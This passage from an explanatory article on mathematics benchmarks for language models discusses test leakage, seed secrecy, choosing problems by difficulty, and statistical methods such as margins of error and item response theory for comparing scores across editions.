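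Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models in which uncertainty about the scoring makes manipulation less worthwhile. This supports having many families in a registry. If each test uses 50 families out of 500, a developer who wants to prepare a model for it has to cover all 500, which may teach the model a good deal of mathematics.

Keeping only the random seed secret is a more open option. The evaluator publishes the code, generates the test with a secret seed, and reveals the seed afterwards so that others can reproduce the test. This protects the exact instances but does not prevent practice on the problem families.

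The random seed must also be hard to guess. VeRA's seeds follow a fixed rule, so anyone with the registry can generate the test in advance. An evaluator could prevent this by adding a secret value to the rule. BeyondBench's training experiment used the seed 42, which programmers often choose by habit.

Short random seeds are vulnerable even when nobody can predict which one will be chosen. Some software accepts only 32-bit seeds, which allow about 4.3 billion draws for any given settings. Srivastava and colleagues report that their system can generate and check 10,000 problems a second on one processor core. At that speed, a developer could produce every possible draw in about five days.

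### What model providers can record

Even if an evaluator keeps the problems secret from the public, testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending them to that developer. Truong and colleagues point out that the developer can record the problems each time, and that they may end up in later training data.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, has a detailed policy against leaks. Its puzzles do not come from a generator, but a private registry would face the same risk. The foundation requires providers to agree not to retain any data from its tests. It also leaves web search off, because a search could reveal a puzzle to outsiders. It calls the set it uses for commercial models "semi-private" because it acknowledges that some puzzles may still leak over time.

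ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year and tracks the difference between scores on its public and semi-private puzzles. If the difference shrinks, models may have had access to the semi-private puzzles, but it would also shrink as both scores approach 100%.

The ARC Prize Foundation also has a fully private set, on which systems run without internet access. It notes that this excludes models such as GPT and Claude, which evaluators can reach only over the internet. Many of the models that people most want to compare therefore can't be tested in the safest way.

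Unlike a fixed set of puzzles, a registry never needs to reuse a recorded instance. But that instance still reveals the family's wording and method. A provider that recorded one test question could use VeRA's technique to build its own version of the family without seeing the evaluator's code.

### An experiment with public and private random seeds

*PARAMETR-Bench*, a personal project that generates physics data for AI agents to analyse, includes a test of whether exact instances leak in practice. The project has published the data, instructions and correct answers for four random seeds, 10 to 13, in the hope that developers' web crawlers will collect them. It keeps a second group of seeds private. The two groups have the same difficulty settings, so a future model that does clearly better on the public group has probably trained on it.

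The experiment has not yet produced a result, because it needs models whose training began after the data appeared. It is also small, with only 16 public instances from four tasks with four random seeds each. If the private group is the same size and a model's scores on single instances have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the two averages would have to differ by about 17 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Finding no difference could mean that the files never entered the training data, that they did but had little effect, or that the test was too small to detect the effect.

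Even a much larger version would detect only leaked exact instances. A model that had practised with the project's generators would improve on both the public and private groups, as Qwen3.5-4B did on ArgGYM's frozen and held-out sets.

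## Setting and keeping the right difficulty

Contest organisers choose problems that will separate students by ability, and an evaluator who reuses those problems can only select among them. A registry lets the evaluator change the problems, but it is hard to predict how a change will affect a model's score.

### Selecting from what contests offer

Epoch AI has placed contest problems on a common difficulty scale. It used ratings by Art of Problem Solving, which trains students for competitions, and by Evan Chen, who coaches the US olympiad team. AIME problems run from 2 for the first three questions of each exam to 6 for the last two. The 2025 IMO had three problems rated 7, two rated 8 and one rated 9.

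In 2025 several models solved more than 95% of the problems at every difficulty rating from 2 to 5. Those ratings cover 26 of the 30 AIME problems, so only the other four could still separate the leading models. GPT-5 scored 69% on those four, but it solved each at least once in four attempts, so its failures came from inconsistency more than inability.

Difficulty ratings meant for people are also an imperfect guide to how hard a problem is for models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of AIME 2026 but scored 72% on Math Kangaroo, the contest for younger pupils that MathArena uses as a vision test. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models often fail when they have to reason directly about a picture instead of first describing it in words.

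In August 2025 the MathArena team therefore used models to select the problems for Apex. The team first searched that year's competitions by hand for problems that leading models might fail. Many required proofs, and the team rewrote these to require a final answer unless that made them much easier. Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 then tried each candidate four times. Problems that went unsolved in all 16 attempts went into Apex, and those solved in only some attempts went into a second set, the Apex Shortlist. Apex ended up with 12 problems and the Shortlist with 48.

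### Why hard sets attract faulty questions

Apex still had 24 problems at a late stage. The team then checked the questions and their human solutions more thoroughly, found that faults made half the problems unsolvable, and removed those.

Even if contests rarely make mistakes, faulty problems can make up much of a set chosen for difficulty. Suppose a team starts with 400 problems, 12 of which (3%) have an ambiguous statement or a wrong official answer, and keeps only the problems that models fail. Models will fail nearly all of these 12 however able they are, because a correct solution does not match the answer key. If they also fail 12 of the 388 sound problems, the team ends up with about 24 "hard" problems, about half of them faulty.

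As models improve, faulty problems make up a larger share of their failures. If the next generation fails only four of the sound problems, 12 of its 16 failures will be on faulty ones. An evaluator who repeats the selection therefore needs to check a larger share of the chosen problems every year, and the checking is slow because models' answers help least on these problems.

Apex is also biased against the four models used to select its problems. They start at 0% by definition, but an equally able model that wasn't used in the selection would probably solve some of the problems. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 problems, and both solve 25 of the same ones. A test made from the problems A failed would include 25 that B solved, so A would score 0% and B would score 50%, although they are equally good.

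Requiring four models from different companies to fail makes Apex less dependent on any one model's weaknesses, but problems can still be selected by luck. If every attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success, all 16 attempts will fail 19% of the time. The models used for selection would then do better on a second try without having improved. Only models that weren't used for selection can be compared fairly on Apex. GPT-5.5 has since reached 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist.

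*AMO-Bench* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combined a milder filter with problems written for the benchmark. Experts with olympiad experience wrote 50 problems at least as hard as IMO problems, all with final answers that software can mark. At least three other experts checked each problem for errors and ambiguity before any model tried it. Several models then attempted each problem three times, and a problem stayed in only if at least two models got it wrong at least once.

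This filter lets through many problems that models can usually solve. A model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will make at least one mistake in three attempts 49% of the time. Even so, AMO-Bench was difficult when it came out in October 2025. The best model, GPT-5, averaged 52.4% over 32 attempts, although it solved more than 90% of AIME problems. It also wrote about 37,000 tokens (word fragments) per AMO-Bench problem, compared with about 7,000 for AIME 2025.

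### Difficulty controls in a registry

A registry offers several ways to make problems harder. In the table, the example of composition comes from VeRA. The others are based on tasks generated with adjustable settings in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025).

| Control | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Count one word in a short paragraph | Count six words in a long one |
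| Depth | Evaluate a logical formula with few nested parts | Evaluate one with many layers |
| Distractors | A word problem with only the facts it needs | The same problem with sentences about people who don't matter |
| Constraints | Find a route between two cities | Find one that also visits five other cities within a budget |
| Composition | Alice gives away some apples | Alice gives away some apples and then buys more |

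Larger settings lowered scores. GPT-4o always got at least one correct answer in five attempts when counting one word in a short paragraph, but did so on only 30% of problems with six words and a longer paragraph. OpenAI's o1 still reached 95% on those harder problems, but fell below 40% with at least three words and texts of 2,000 words or more. These models are now old, but the reason for the decline applies to newer ones too. Malek and colleagues stress that the tasks became more tedious but not fundamentally harder, and each extra step gave the model another chance to make a mistake.

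A variation on the earlier counting question shows the difference. How many positive integers below N are divisible by none of the first k prime numbers? With N = 1,000 and k = 3, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and the answer is

999 − (499 + 333 + 199) + (166 + 99 + 66) − 33 = 266.

The calculation starts with all 999 numbers and subtracts the multiples of each prime. It then adds back the multiples of 6, 10 and 15, which it has subtracted more than once. This puts the multiples of 30 back into the count, so it subtracts them at the end.

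With three primes, the calculation has seven terms after the initial 999, and with k primes it has 2ᵏ − 1. Ten primes therefore give 1,023 terms, if N is large enough that none of them is zero. A model that makes one mistake per thousand terms would get the three-prime version right 99% of the time and the ten-prime version only 36% of the time, even though both use the same method.

If the model can run code, k = 10 becomes as easy as k = 3, because a dozen lines of code compute all 1,023 terms without an error.

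Allowing the model to run code also changes the effect of N. With N = 1,000, a program can test every number in turn, so the model does not need the formula. With N = 10³⁰, no computer could finish that search, so the model has to find the method before it can write a useful program. Without code, a very large N mostly adds arithmetic. An evaluator therefore has to decide which tools to allow before setting the difficulty.

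### When the easier version scores lower

Making a problem easier does not always help a model. Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and changed each as little as possible to make the answer obvious. One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

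The chameleons can never all match. The three numbers leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3. Each meeting lowers two of the numbers by 1 and raises the other by 2, which shifts all three remainders by the same amount, so they stay different. For all the chameleons to match, two of the numbers would have to be zero and so have the same remainder.

The easy version has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Models that solved the original puzzles well did poorly on the easy versions, often because they repeated the reasoning for the famous puzzle. Every model did better when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the story, for example to football fans who switch teams. Models can therefore fail on easy instances of a family built from a famous problem for reasons that have little to do with difficulty.

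Results on PARAMETR-Bench, the personal project that generates physics data, were similarly surprising. Its easy, medium and hard levels differ in the amount of data, the noise and the precision that an answer needs, and its developer set the levels by what a person would find harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored lowest on the hard level, as intended, but did better on medium than on easy.

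The developer suggests that levels harder for people may not be harder for models, or that the result may be chance, since each level had only eight instances. The scoring could also be responsible, because harder levels have more data but each type of measurement keeps the same total weight. One mistake loses a third of the marks for a step that asks for the distances of three galaxies, but only a thirtieth if the step asks for 30. A model can therefore score higher on a larger task even if it makes more mistakes.

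### Tuning the settings to a target score

Since the labels "easy" and "hard" are unreliable, an evaluator can instead measure the difficulty and adjust the settings. Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, had a language model do this. The evaluator specifies a target, such as 50% correct, and a model for which it should hold. Each round then has four steps:

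1. A second model, the designer, reads a description of the task and proposes settings.
2. The generator produces a small set of problems with those settings.
3. The model under test attempts them.
4. The designer receives the score and uses it to propose better settings.

After ten rounds, the system keeps the settings that came closest to the target and generates a larger test from them.

The team aimed for o4-mini scores of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% on three kinds of task. In the arithmetic task, the model must find operations that turn one number into another. In the spatial task, it tracks objects on a board as the objects or the board move and turn. In the airline task, it acts as a customer service agent, and the settings include the number of passengers and bags. The table compares three designers with a random search that reuses its better settings.

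| Task | Random search | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 13.1 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| Spatial reasoning | 8.4 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Airline service | 21.3 | 13.2 | 7.7 | 10.3 |

*Average distance from the target score on the final test, in percentage points*

Every designer beat random search on every task. Dsouza and colleagues describe their method as two to four times better than the alternatives, but its advantage over random search in these results ranges from 1.1 to 2.8 times. The team repeated each experiment only three times, so the uncertainty is also large. A designer with an average error of around ten points can avoid making a test that everyone passes or everyone fails, but can't reliably hit a target of 50% rather than 60%.

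The settings were less accurate on the final test than during the search. GPT-5's average error on the airline task rose from 5.3 points to 13.2. This is probably partly because the system picks the best of ten rounds, each scored on a small set of problems, so the winner may have been close to the target by luck. An evaluator should therefore measure the chosen settings again on new problems before relying on them.

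Some targets were out of reach because the settings did not control the difficulty well. The arithmetic task had its largest errors at the 25% target because some of its long problems were easy. Its two-number operations use the same number twice, so subtracting always gives 0. A hidden sequence of ten operations that ends in a subtraction therefore gives 0, which the model can reach in one step. The other two tasks had their largest errors at the 90% target because they were hard to make easy enough.

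The team also asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent the settings for the airline task, and it added features such as how cooperative the customer is. With these settings, some errors at the medium and hard targets were below two points, but errors at the easier targets reached 24 points, compared with about 16 for human-designed settings. Choosing what to vary still seems to need human judgment.

A target score is tied to the model used for tuning. The order of difficulty was the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash as for o4-mini, but a stronger model will score above the target and a weaker one below it. To compare models, an evaluator has to test them all with the same settings, because retuning the test until each model scored 50% would make them all look equally good.

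### How far VeRA can harden a problem

When VeRA changes a calculation to make a problem harder, GPT-5 may restrict the allowed values, add an intermediate quantity, shift the range the generator draws from, or replace a special case with a general one. GPT-5 writes up to five modified problems for each source problem. A second version of the test includes only the one GPT-5 ranks hardest of five.

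Cheng and colleagues measured the average accuracy of 16 models on the originals and on both kinds of modified problem.

| Source | Original | Modified | Judged hardest of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2001 | 89.8% | About 74% | Not tested |
| AIME-2024-II | 84.91% | 68.71% | 58.57% |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 59.45% | 55.02% |
| AMO-Bench | 31.75% | 44.56% | 40.16% |

The method worked on the sources that models had nearly solved. On the original versions of the 14 problems in AIME-2024-II, taken from the second 2024 exam, seven of the 16 models scored at least 90%, and the top four were within 1.4 points of each other. On the hardest modified versions, the top four were spread over 11.5 points.

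Part of the fall from 84.91% to 58.57% comes from familiarity, since fresh instances of the AIME 2024 problems lowered the average to 70.25% without any change to the calculation. The ordinary modified problems were only slightly harder, at 68.71%. The two figures cover different sets of problems, 30 in one case and 14 in the other, but they suggest that most of the added difficulty came from selection. Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of selection on three sources. It lowered scores by 9.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points before the expert repairs, and 15 of the 16 models did worse on the selected problems from each source.

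However, little evidence supports the wider spread on AIME-2024-II. Three of the 14 hardest problems went unsolved by every model, which limits scores to 78.6%. Cheng and colleagues report that no model exceeded 79%, so the best one may have solved nearly all of the other 11. Experts repaired and accepted the three unsolved problems, but the experience with Apex is a reason to check such problems again.

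On AMO-Bench the method backfired, as the modified problems were easier than the originals. Across the four sources, the accuracy on modified problems, H, roughly follows a straight line in the accuracy on the originals, S:

H = 30 + 0.47 × S

For AMO-Bench the line predicts 30 + 0.47 × 31.75 = 44.9%, close to the actual 44.56%. Modification leaves the difficulty unchanged where H equals S:

S = 30 + 0.47 × S
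0.53 × S = 30
S ≈ 56.6

Modification makes sources with scores above about 57% harder and those with lower scores easier. Based on the slope of the line through the results, scores on the modified problems end up a little less than half as far from 57% as scores on the originals were. Beyond-AIME started near 57%, and its score barely changed. For the problems that GPT-5 judged hardest, a line through the three results puts the score at which modification leaves difficulty unchanged at 47.5%, so selecting these problems lowers that score by about nine points.

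Cheng and colleagues suggest three reasons why AMO-Bench became easier:

- An and colleagues had chosen its problems because models failed them. A new problem based on one of these does not go through the same filter, so it is likely to be closer to average difficulty.
- A program has to compute every answer, which favours problems that a computer can solve by trying cases.
- GPT-5's check of the answers is most likely to reject the hardest problems.

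All three explanations are plausible, but the study does not show how much each contributes. Drawing fresh instances of AMO-Bench problems without changing the calculation would help separate them. If the fresh instances were also easier than the originals, the way An and colleagues selected the problems would explain much of the result. If not, the need for a program and the judge's check would be the more likely causes.

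The 57% level could change, because it comes from four sources and 16 models released in 2025, and newer models would score higher on the same problems. Cheng and colleagues expect that using a stronger model as writer or judge could produce harder problems. For now, VeRA can extend the useful life of contests that have become too easy, but it can't replace people who write problems at the limit of what models can do.

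### Problems nobody has solved

Evaluators who use open problems don't need to know the answers. Epoch AI has one set of 50 open problems and another of 68 from Paul Erdős. These start out as hard as possible, since no person has solved them. But Manrique, Xia and Szeider (2026) point out in *SqueezeBench* that such a set shrinks as models improve. Once somebody publishes a solution, a later model may reproduce it. A model that makes real progress without solving the problem also gets little or no credit.

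Some newer benchmarks instead use problems where every answer can in principle be improved. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) presents 14 families of such problems and tests models on 69 instances. In one instance, the task is to build the largest possible network in which each point has at most four neighbours and any two points are at most five steps apart. A program checks these conditions and counts the points. The largest published network has 364 points. GPT-6 Astra built one with 203, for a score of 203/364, or 0.56.

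Zhang scores a valid answer by dividing its result by the reference result, or the reverse where a smaller result is better. An answer that matches the reference therefore scores 1, and a better one scores more. An invalid answer scores 0. The overall score is the average over all 69 instances, multiplied by 100. An evaluator can make the test harder by asking for larger constructions from the same family.

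| Model, at high effort | Without tools | With code and web access | Published records matched with tools, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.81 | 180.06 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.90 | 143.16 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.85 | 119.35 | 23 |

Models scored above 100 only by beating references that came from Zhang's own algorithms, which may be weaker than published constructions. These algorithms supplied the references for 39 instances. For the other 30, the reference is the best published result, and no model beat any of them, so the scores do not show that models have surpassed human mathematicians. On one of the 39, a problem about sets of strings, GPT-6 Astra found a set nine times as large as the reference. That answer added 13 points to its overall score, while matching a published record adds only 1.4.

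The choice of references also affects the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 leads overall, mainly because of one string problem and a family of problems about placing points in a square or triangle, but GPT-6 Astra matched more of the published records. On those 30 instances, the three models averaged between 0.96 and 1.00 with tools, so their scores were close together even though the scale has no upper limit. Web access may have helped them find the published constructions.

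Zhang also tested whether more computing time alone would make the problems easy. In eight of the families, giving the reference algorithms 600 seconds instead of 10 improved their results by less than 10% on every instance measured. These families are better protected against brute force than the long counting question, although a model that can run code may find a better algorithm. Larger instances can still test endurance as well as ideas. Without tools, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.90 at medium effort but 43.73 at high effort, because it ran out of space on 32 of the 69 problems.

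SqueezeBench, from TU Wien, raises the standard after every success. Each of its ten problems asks for a quantity that depends on a number n. One asks for the length of the shortest ruler with n marks on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. For four marks, the answer is 6, with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6. For large n, nobody knows the shortest length, so the benchmark keeps two records, one for a formula or program that gives a lower limit for every n and another for one that gives an upper limit.

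To replace a record, a model must submit a new limit with a Lean proof that it is correct, no worse than the old one for any n, and better for at least one n. The next model then has to beat the new record. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 made 82 accepted improvements in 18.9 hours of work. Newer agents, mostly based on Claude Fable 5.1, started from those records and made 60 more improvements, beating 19 of the 20 records again.

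Much of this progress was catching up with published mathematics, partly because the initial records were deliberately simple and the agents could search the web. For rulers with 28 marks, the newer agents lowered the upper record from 1,570 to 585, which mathematicians already knew was the shortest possible. The lower record is still 536. Only an exhaustive computer search has shown that no ruler shorter than 585 exists, and SqueezeBench limits how much computation a proof may use. This limit also stops models from submitting brute-force programs that nobody could improve on.

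SqueezeBench has no overall score, because each record can improve for some values of n and not others. The number of accepted submissions would not be a reliable substitute, since later models face stronger records and a model can split one improvement into several submissions. Manrique and colleagues propose giving each model the same starting records and the same budget, then comparing the records it reaches, but they have not yet run such a comparison. All ten problems come from one area of mathematics. If no model can improve any record, the benchmark will no longer distinguish between them, even though better answers remain possible.

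## Comparing scores from one edition to the next

Renewing a benchmark reduces the risk that models have seen the problems, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 85% on this year's edition of a contest and its successor scores 92% on next year's, the successor may be better at mathematics, the new problems may be easier, or the difference may be due to chance.

The choice of problems can greatly affect scores. The twelve models in the main results table of Balunovic and colleagues averaged 89% on AIME 2025, 82% on HMMT and 76% on CMIMC. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on AIME but only 58.1% on CMIMC.

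The mix of topics also affects scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97% of the algebra problems in that year's short-answer contests but 70% of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. If a 30-problem edition replaced three algebra problems with three in combinatorics, the model's expected score would fall by almost three percentage points.

### Chance on a 30-problem contest

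MathArena collects four answers per problem, so a 30-problem contest gives 120 answers. If all of them are independent and each has a 90% chance of being right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 120) = 0.054, or 5.4 points.

MathArena calculates its published margins this way. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, for example, scored 90.0 ± 5.4 on both AIME and HMMT in 2025.

However, a model's four answers to one problem tend to agree. In the extreme case, it always solves 27 of the problems and always fails the other three. It would then score exactly 90% every time it took this contest, so a margin of 5.4 points would be too wide. But it would be too narrow for predicting the model's score on another edition. The repeated answers add no information about new problems, so the evaluator has only 30 independent results:

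1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) = 0.107, or 10.7 points.

Most models fall somewhere between these cases. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between two answers to the same problem, the margin for a new edition is 5.4 × √(1 + 3ρ). A correlation of 0.5 gives a margin of about 8.5 points.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) explains that statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also distinguishes accuracy on one fixed set of problems from "generalized accuracy" over the wider population that the problems represent.

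MathArena has checked its margins of error only for repeated runs on the same problems. Its paper *Beyond Benchmarks* estimated each model's chance of solving each problem, treated the estimates as the truth, and simulated 1,000 new runs. The 95% intervals contained the true average 96% of the time, so they are reliable for repeated runs of one edition. The simulation never drew new problems, so it did not test the intervals for comparisons between editions.

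A comparison between editions combines the uncertainty of both scores. If each score has a margin of error of 10.7 points, the difference has a margin of √2 × 10.7, or about 15 points. The 7-point rise from 85% to 92% in the opening example could easily be luck, even if both editions were equally hard.

Comparing two models on the same edition is easier because they face the same problems. Balunovic and colleagues pair up the two models' answers and randomly swap answers within each pair, many times. If the swapped data rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, the difference is significant. They then count how many models are significantly better or worse than a given model, which gives a range for its rank. Grok 4 led HMMT 2025, but its rank could be anywhere from first to sixth. Averaging over four contests reduced the margin of error on GPT-5's score to 2.4 points, but its rank still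 ranged from first to fourth. The test swaps individual answers, not whole problems, so these ranges may also be too narrow for predicting ranks on a new edition.

### Do different contests agree on the ranking?

If rankings are stable, an evaluator can compare models' ranks across editions even when the scores are not comparable. Balunovic and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.8 between AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, and concluded that results from one contest generalise well to similar ones.

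Much of this agreement comes from including models of very different ability. On AIME, for instance, the scores ran from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 95% for GPT-5. For the twelve models in the main table, the published scores give lower correlations:

| Contests | Rank correlation among the twelve models |
|---|---|
| AIME and HMMT | 0.63 |
| AIME and CMIMC | 0.59 |
| HMMT and CMIMC | 0.71 |

GLM 4.5 came second of the twelve models on AIME but eighth on HMMT. Some of this disagreement is due to chance, since many of the scores are close. A single contest is enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but a buyer choosing between the leaders should look at several.

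### Shared problems, shared models and human results

To compare scores from two editions, an evaluator needs something the editions have in common. Exam boards often repeat some questions, known as anchor items. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends this for AI benchmarks, because equal scores on different problems can represent different levels of ability. Its example of losing this link is the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The leaderboard's tests changed between versions 1 and 2, but one test, BIG-Bench, stayed partly comparable and might still link the two sets of scores.

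An evaluator can also rerun older models on the new edition. If a model scored 80% last year and scores 70% this year, the new problems are probably harder, by about ten points for a model of that ability. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses shared models to put separate parts of a large benchmark on one scale, and notes that having every human candidate answer every question is rarely feasible. An open-weight model also doesn't change between editions, as a student would by learning. But if the older model had trained on last year's problems, the new edition would look harder than it is. MathArena drops older models to save money, which also leaves it with fewer models for comparing editions.

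Human percentiles are another way to compare editions of contests that publish students' results. Balunovic and colleagues used them to look for contamination in AIME 2024. The method assumes that each year's students are equally strong, and it is less useful for the best models because so few students score as high. The human top-1% score on AIME 2025 was 84.4%, while GPT-5 scored 95%.

### Linking two editions with item response theory

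Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the problems together. MathArena uses this model:

p = σ(α(θ − d))

- p is the probability that the model solves the problem.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- d is the problem's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- α (alpha) is the problem's discrimination, which sets how quickly p rises with ability.
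- σ (sigma) is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability.

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when α = 1 and 88% when α = 2.

This invented example links two small editions. January's has problems A and B, and February's has B and C. Each model has taken only one edition, with enough attempts at each problem to measure the model's success rate on it accurately. For simplicity, α is 1 for every problem.

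| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, January | 73% | 50% | – | 62% |
| Newer model, February | – | 73% | 50% | 62% |

The averages are equal, but the newer model did better on the problem they share. The starting point of the scale is arbitrary, so the older model's ability can be set to 0. The rest follows in four steps:

1. The older model solves B half the time, so B has difficulty 0.
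2. It solves A 73% of the time, so A is one unit easier, at −1.
3. The newer model solves B 73% of the time, so its ability is 1.
4. It solves C half the time, so C has difficulty 1.

The model can now predict the missing results. The older model should solve C with probability σ(0 − 1), or 27%, and the newer one should solve A with probability σ(1 + 1), or 88%. Over all three problems, the older model would average 50% and the newer one 70%, an improvement that was hidden because February's edition was harder.

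### When the shared problems leak

The same numbers could also arise if the two models are equally able but problem B leaked after January and entered the newer model's training data. The newer model would then have ability 0 and solve B 73% of the time only because of the leak. C would have difficulty 0, the same as B. The calculation would wrongly count the leak as an improvement of one unit and make C look harder than it is.

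Problems repeated from one edition to the next are especially likely to leak, since they have been in use the longest. Contest problems are public from the first day, so repeating them is a poor way to make scores comparable across editions unless the evaluator tests only models whose training data ends before the contest.

With more shared problems, an evaluator can look for ones that don't fit with the rest. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for the Duolingo English Test, a language exam whose question bank changes constantly. The method analyses each quarter's answers separately, so each quarter has its own zero point and unit. The formula θ_ref = Aθ + B converts one quarter's scale to another's, and the shared questions determine A and B. After a provisional conversion, the method drops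 the tenth of the shared questions that fit worst, and it repeats this up to five times.

The conversion is an estimate, so it is calculated 200 times from different plausible values of the question parameters, and the variation is carried into the final results. The linked difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies a similar check to translated benchmarks. Its anchors are the quarter of problems whose difficulty ranking changes least between languages, and it tests each of the other problems for a shift in difficulty. The same check could flag a repeated problem that has suddenly become easier.

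*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) selects stable problems for scoring each model without using answers from any model by the same developer, so a developer's own results can't influence the selection. The paper compares models on one benchmark, but the same precaution would also suit selecting problems to link editions.

These checks flag problems that differ from the rest. If most of the shared problems have leaked to a similar extent, the leaked ones become the baseline, and the few clean ones look suspicious.

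### How much data a link needs

Duolingo's method worked with hundreds of thousands of test-takers per quarter, far more than AI benchmarks have. A Stanford archive holds the individual responses that Balunovic and colleagues collected for MathArena, covering 1,734 items and 104 AI systems. Outsiders can use these to fit their own statistical models, but Costa cites simulations in which item response theory gave unstable results when the systems were few or closely related. Several versions of GPT-5, for example, provide less information than the same number of unrelated systems.

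Costa's own examples show how uncertain a link between versions can be. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Seven systems have results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's test. On a logarithmic scale, the new results rise 1.206 times as fast as the old ones (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). If one system could handle tasks twice as long as another could on the old version, it would handle tasks about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Multiplying every old result by the same factor would therefore not make the two versions comparable.

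Seven systems are too few to measure such a stretch precisely. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 to 31 shared systems, and recommends choosing systems that cover a wide range of scores and developers.

The comparison also depends on the scale. Six systems have scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Differences between systems were about 31% larger on the new test in percentage points, but about the same size in log-odds, the scale that item response theory uses. This is a reason to link editions on log-odds, because percentages compress differences near 100%. Six systems are too few to settle the question, though, and MMLU-Pro also changed the number of answer options and the reasoning required.

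### How MathArena uses the method

MathArena uses item response theory mainly to estimate results for models that it hasn't run on every benchmark. It finds the ability of each model, and the difficulty and discrimination of each question, that make the observed answers most probable. A model's "expected performance" is its average predicted probability of a correct answer over all questions. This lets the leaderboard rank models that were run on different benchmarks.

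The approach follows *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which links whole benchmarks through their average scores because results on single questions are often unavailable. Under that method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. MathArena has results for each question, so it can avoid this problem by fitting each question separately.

The team tested how much the ranking depends on its choices. Giving every question the same discrimination produced almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. When the team removed one family of benchmarks at a time, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten throughout, and the largest move among the ten was five places. The top group is therefore stable, but five places is a large shift within a group of ten.

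Neither test would detect whether a shared problem had leaked, and both still rely on the assumption that a single number describes each model's ability. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 67% and 66% on ArXivMath but 38% and 16% on BrokenArXiv's false theorems, a gap nobody could have predicted from their ArXivMath scores.

### Repeated draws from a registry

With a registry, the evaluator can avoid most of this work. If the families, the range of inputs and the number of questions from each family all stay the same, two editions differ only in their random draws. They are equally hard on average, so the evaluator can compare scores directly. Questions are also easy to generate, so each edition can include enough of them to keep random error small. With 1,000 independent questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points at 95% confidence.

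But instances of one family require the same skill, so a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others. As with repeated answers to a contest problem, this matters when the evaluator wants to generalise. If there are m instances per family, and ρ is now the correlation between results within a family, 1,000 instances are worth only

1,000 / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent problems. With ten families of 100 instances and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 92.

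| Correlation within a family | Margin with 10 families of 100 | Margin with 100 families of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.9 | ±1.9 |
| 0.1 | ±6.1 | ±2.6 |
| 0.5 | ±13.2 | ±4.4 |
| 1 | ±18.6 | ±5.9 |

*Approximate 95% margins, in percentage points, for a score of 90% on 1,000 instances when generalising to other families of the same kind*

The margin of 1.9 points still applies to next month's draw from the same ten families. Such a registry can measure a small change in those ten skills very precisely and still be a poor guide to general mathematical ability. Adding families makes it a better guide more than adding instances does. Using different families each month makes scores somewhat less comparable, so the evaluator has to balance the families' difficulty or link the editions.

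Instances from the same family also share errors. If one of ten equally represented families has a faulty answer program, a model that solves that family's problems correctly can lose up to ten points. Because errors are shared, the upper limit that Cheng and colleagues give for VeRA's error rate rises from 1.4% to 2% when they count each family only once.

Practice on the families can also raise scores, as it did on ArgGYM, so even when scores from two months can be compared fairly, the difference may not reflect general ability.

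Registries could also help link contests. An evaluator could anchor every edition with new instances from the same few private families, so that no question appears twice. Similarly, the Duolingo test already predicts a new question's difficulty from its features and corrects the prediction as answers come in. Anchoring on families would protect the link from leaked instances, but not from practice on the families.

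### Recording the version

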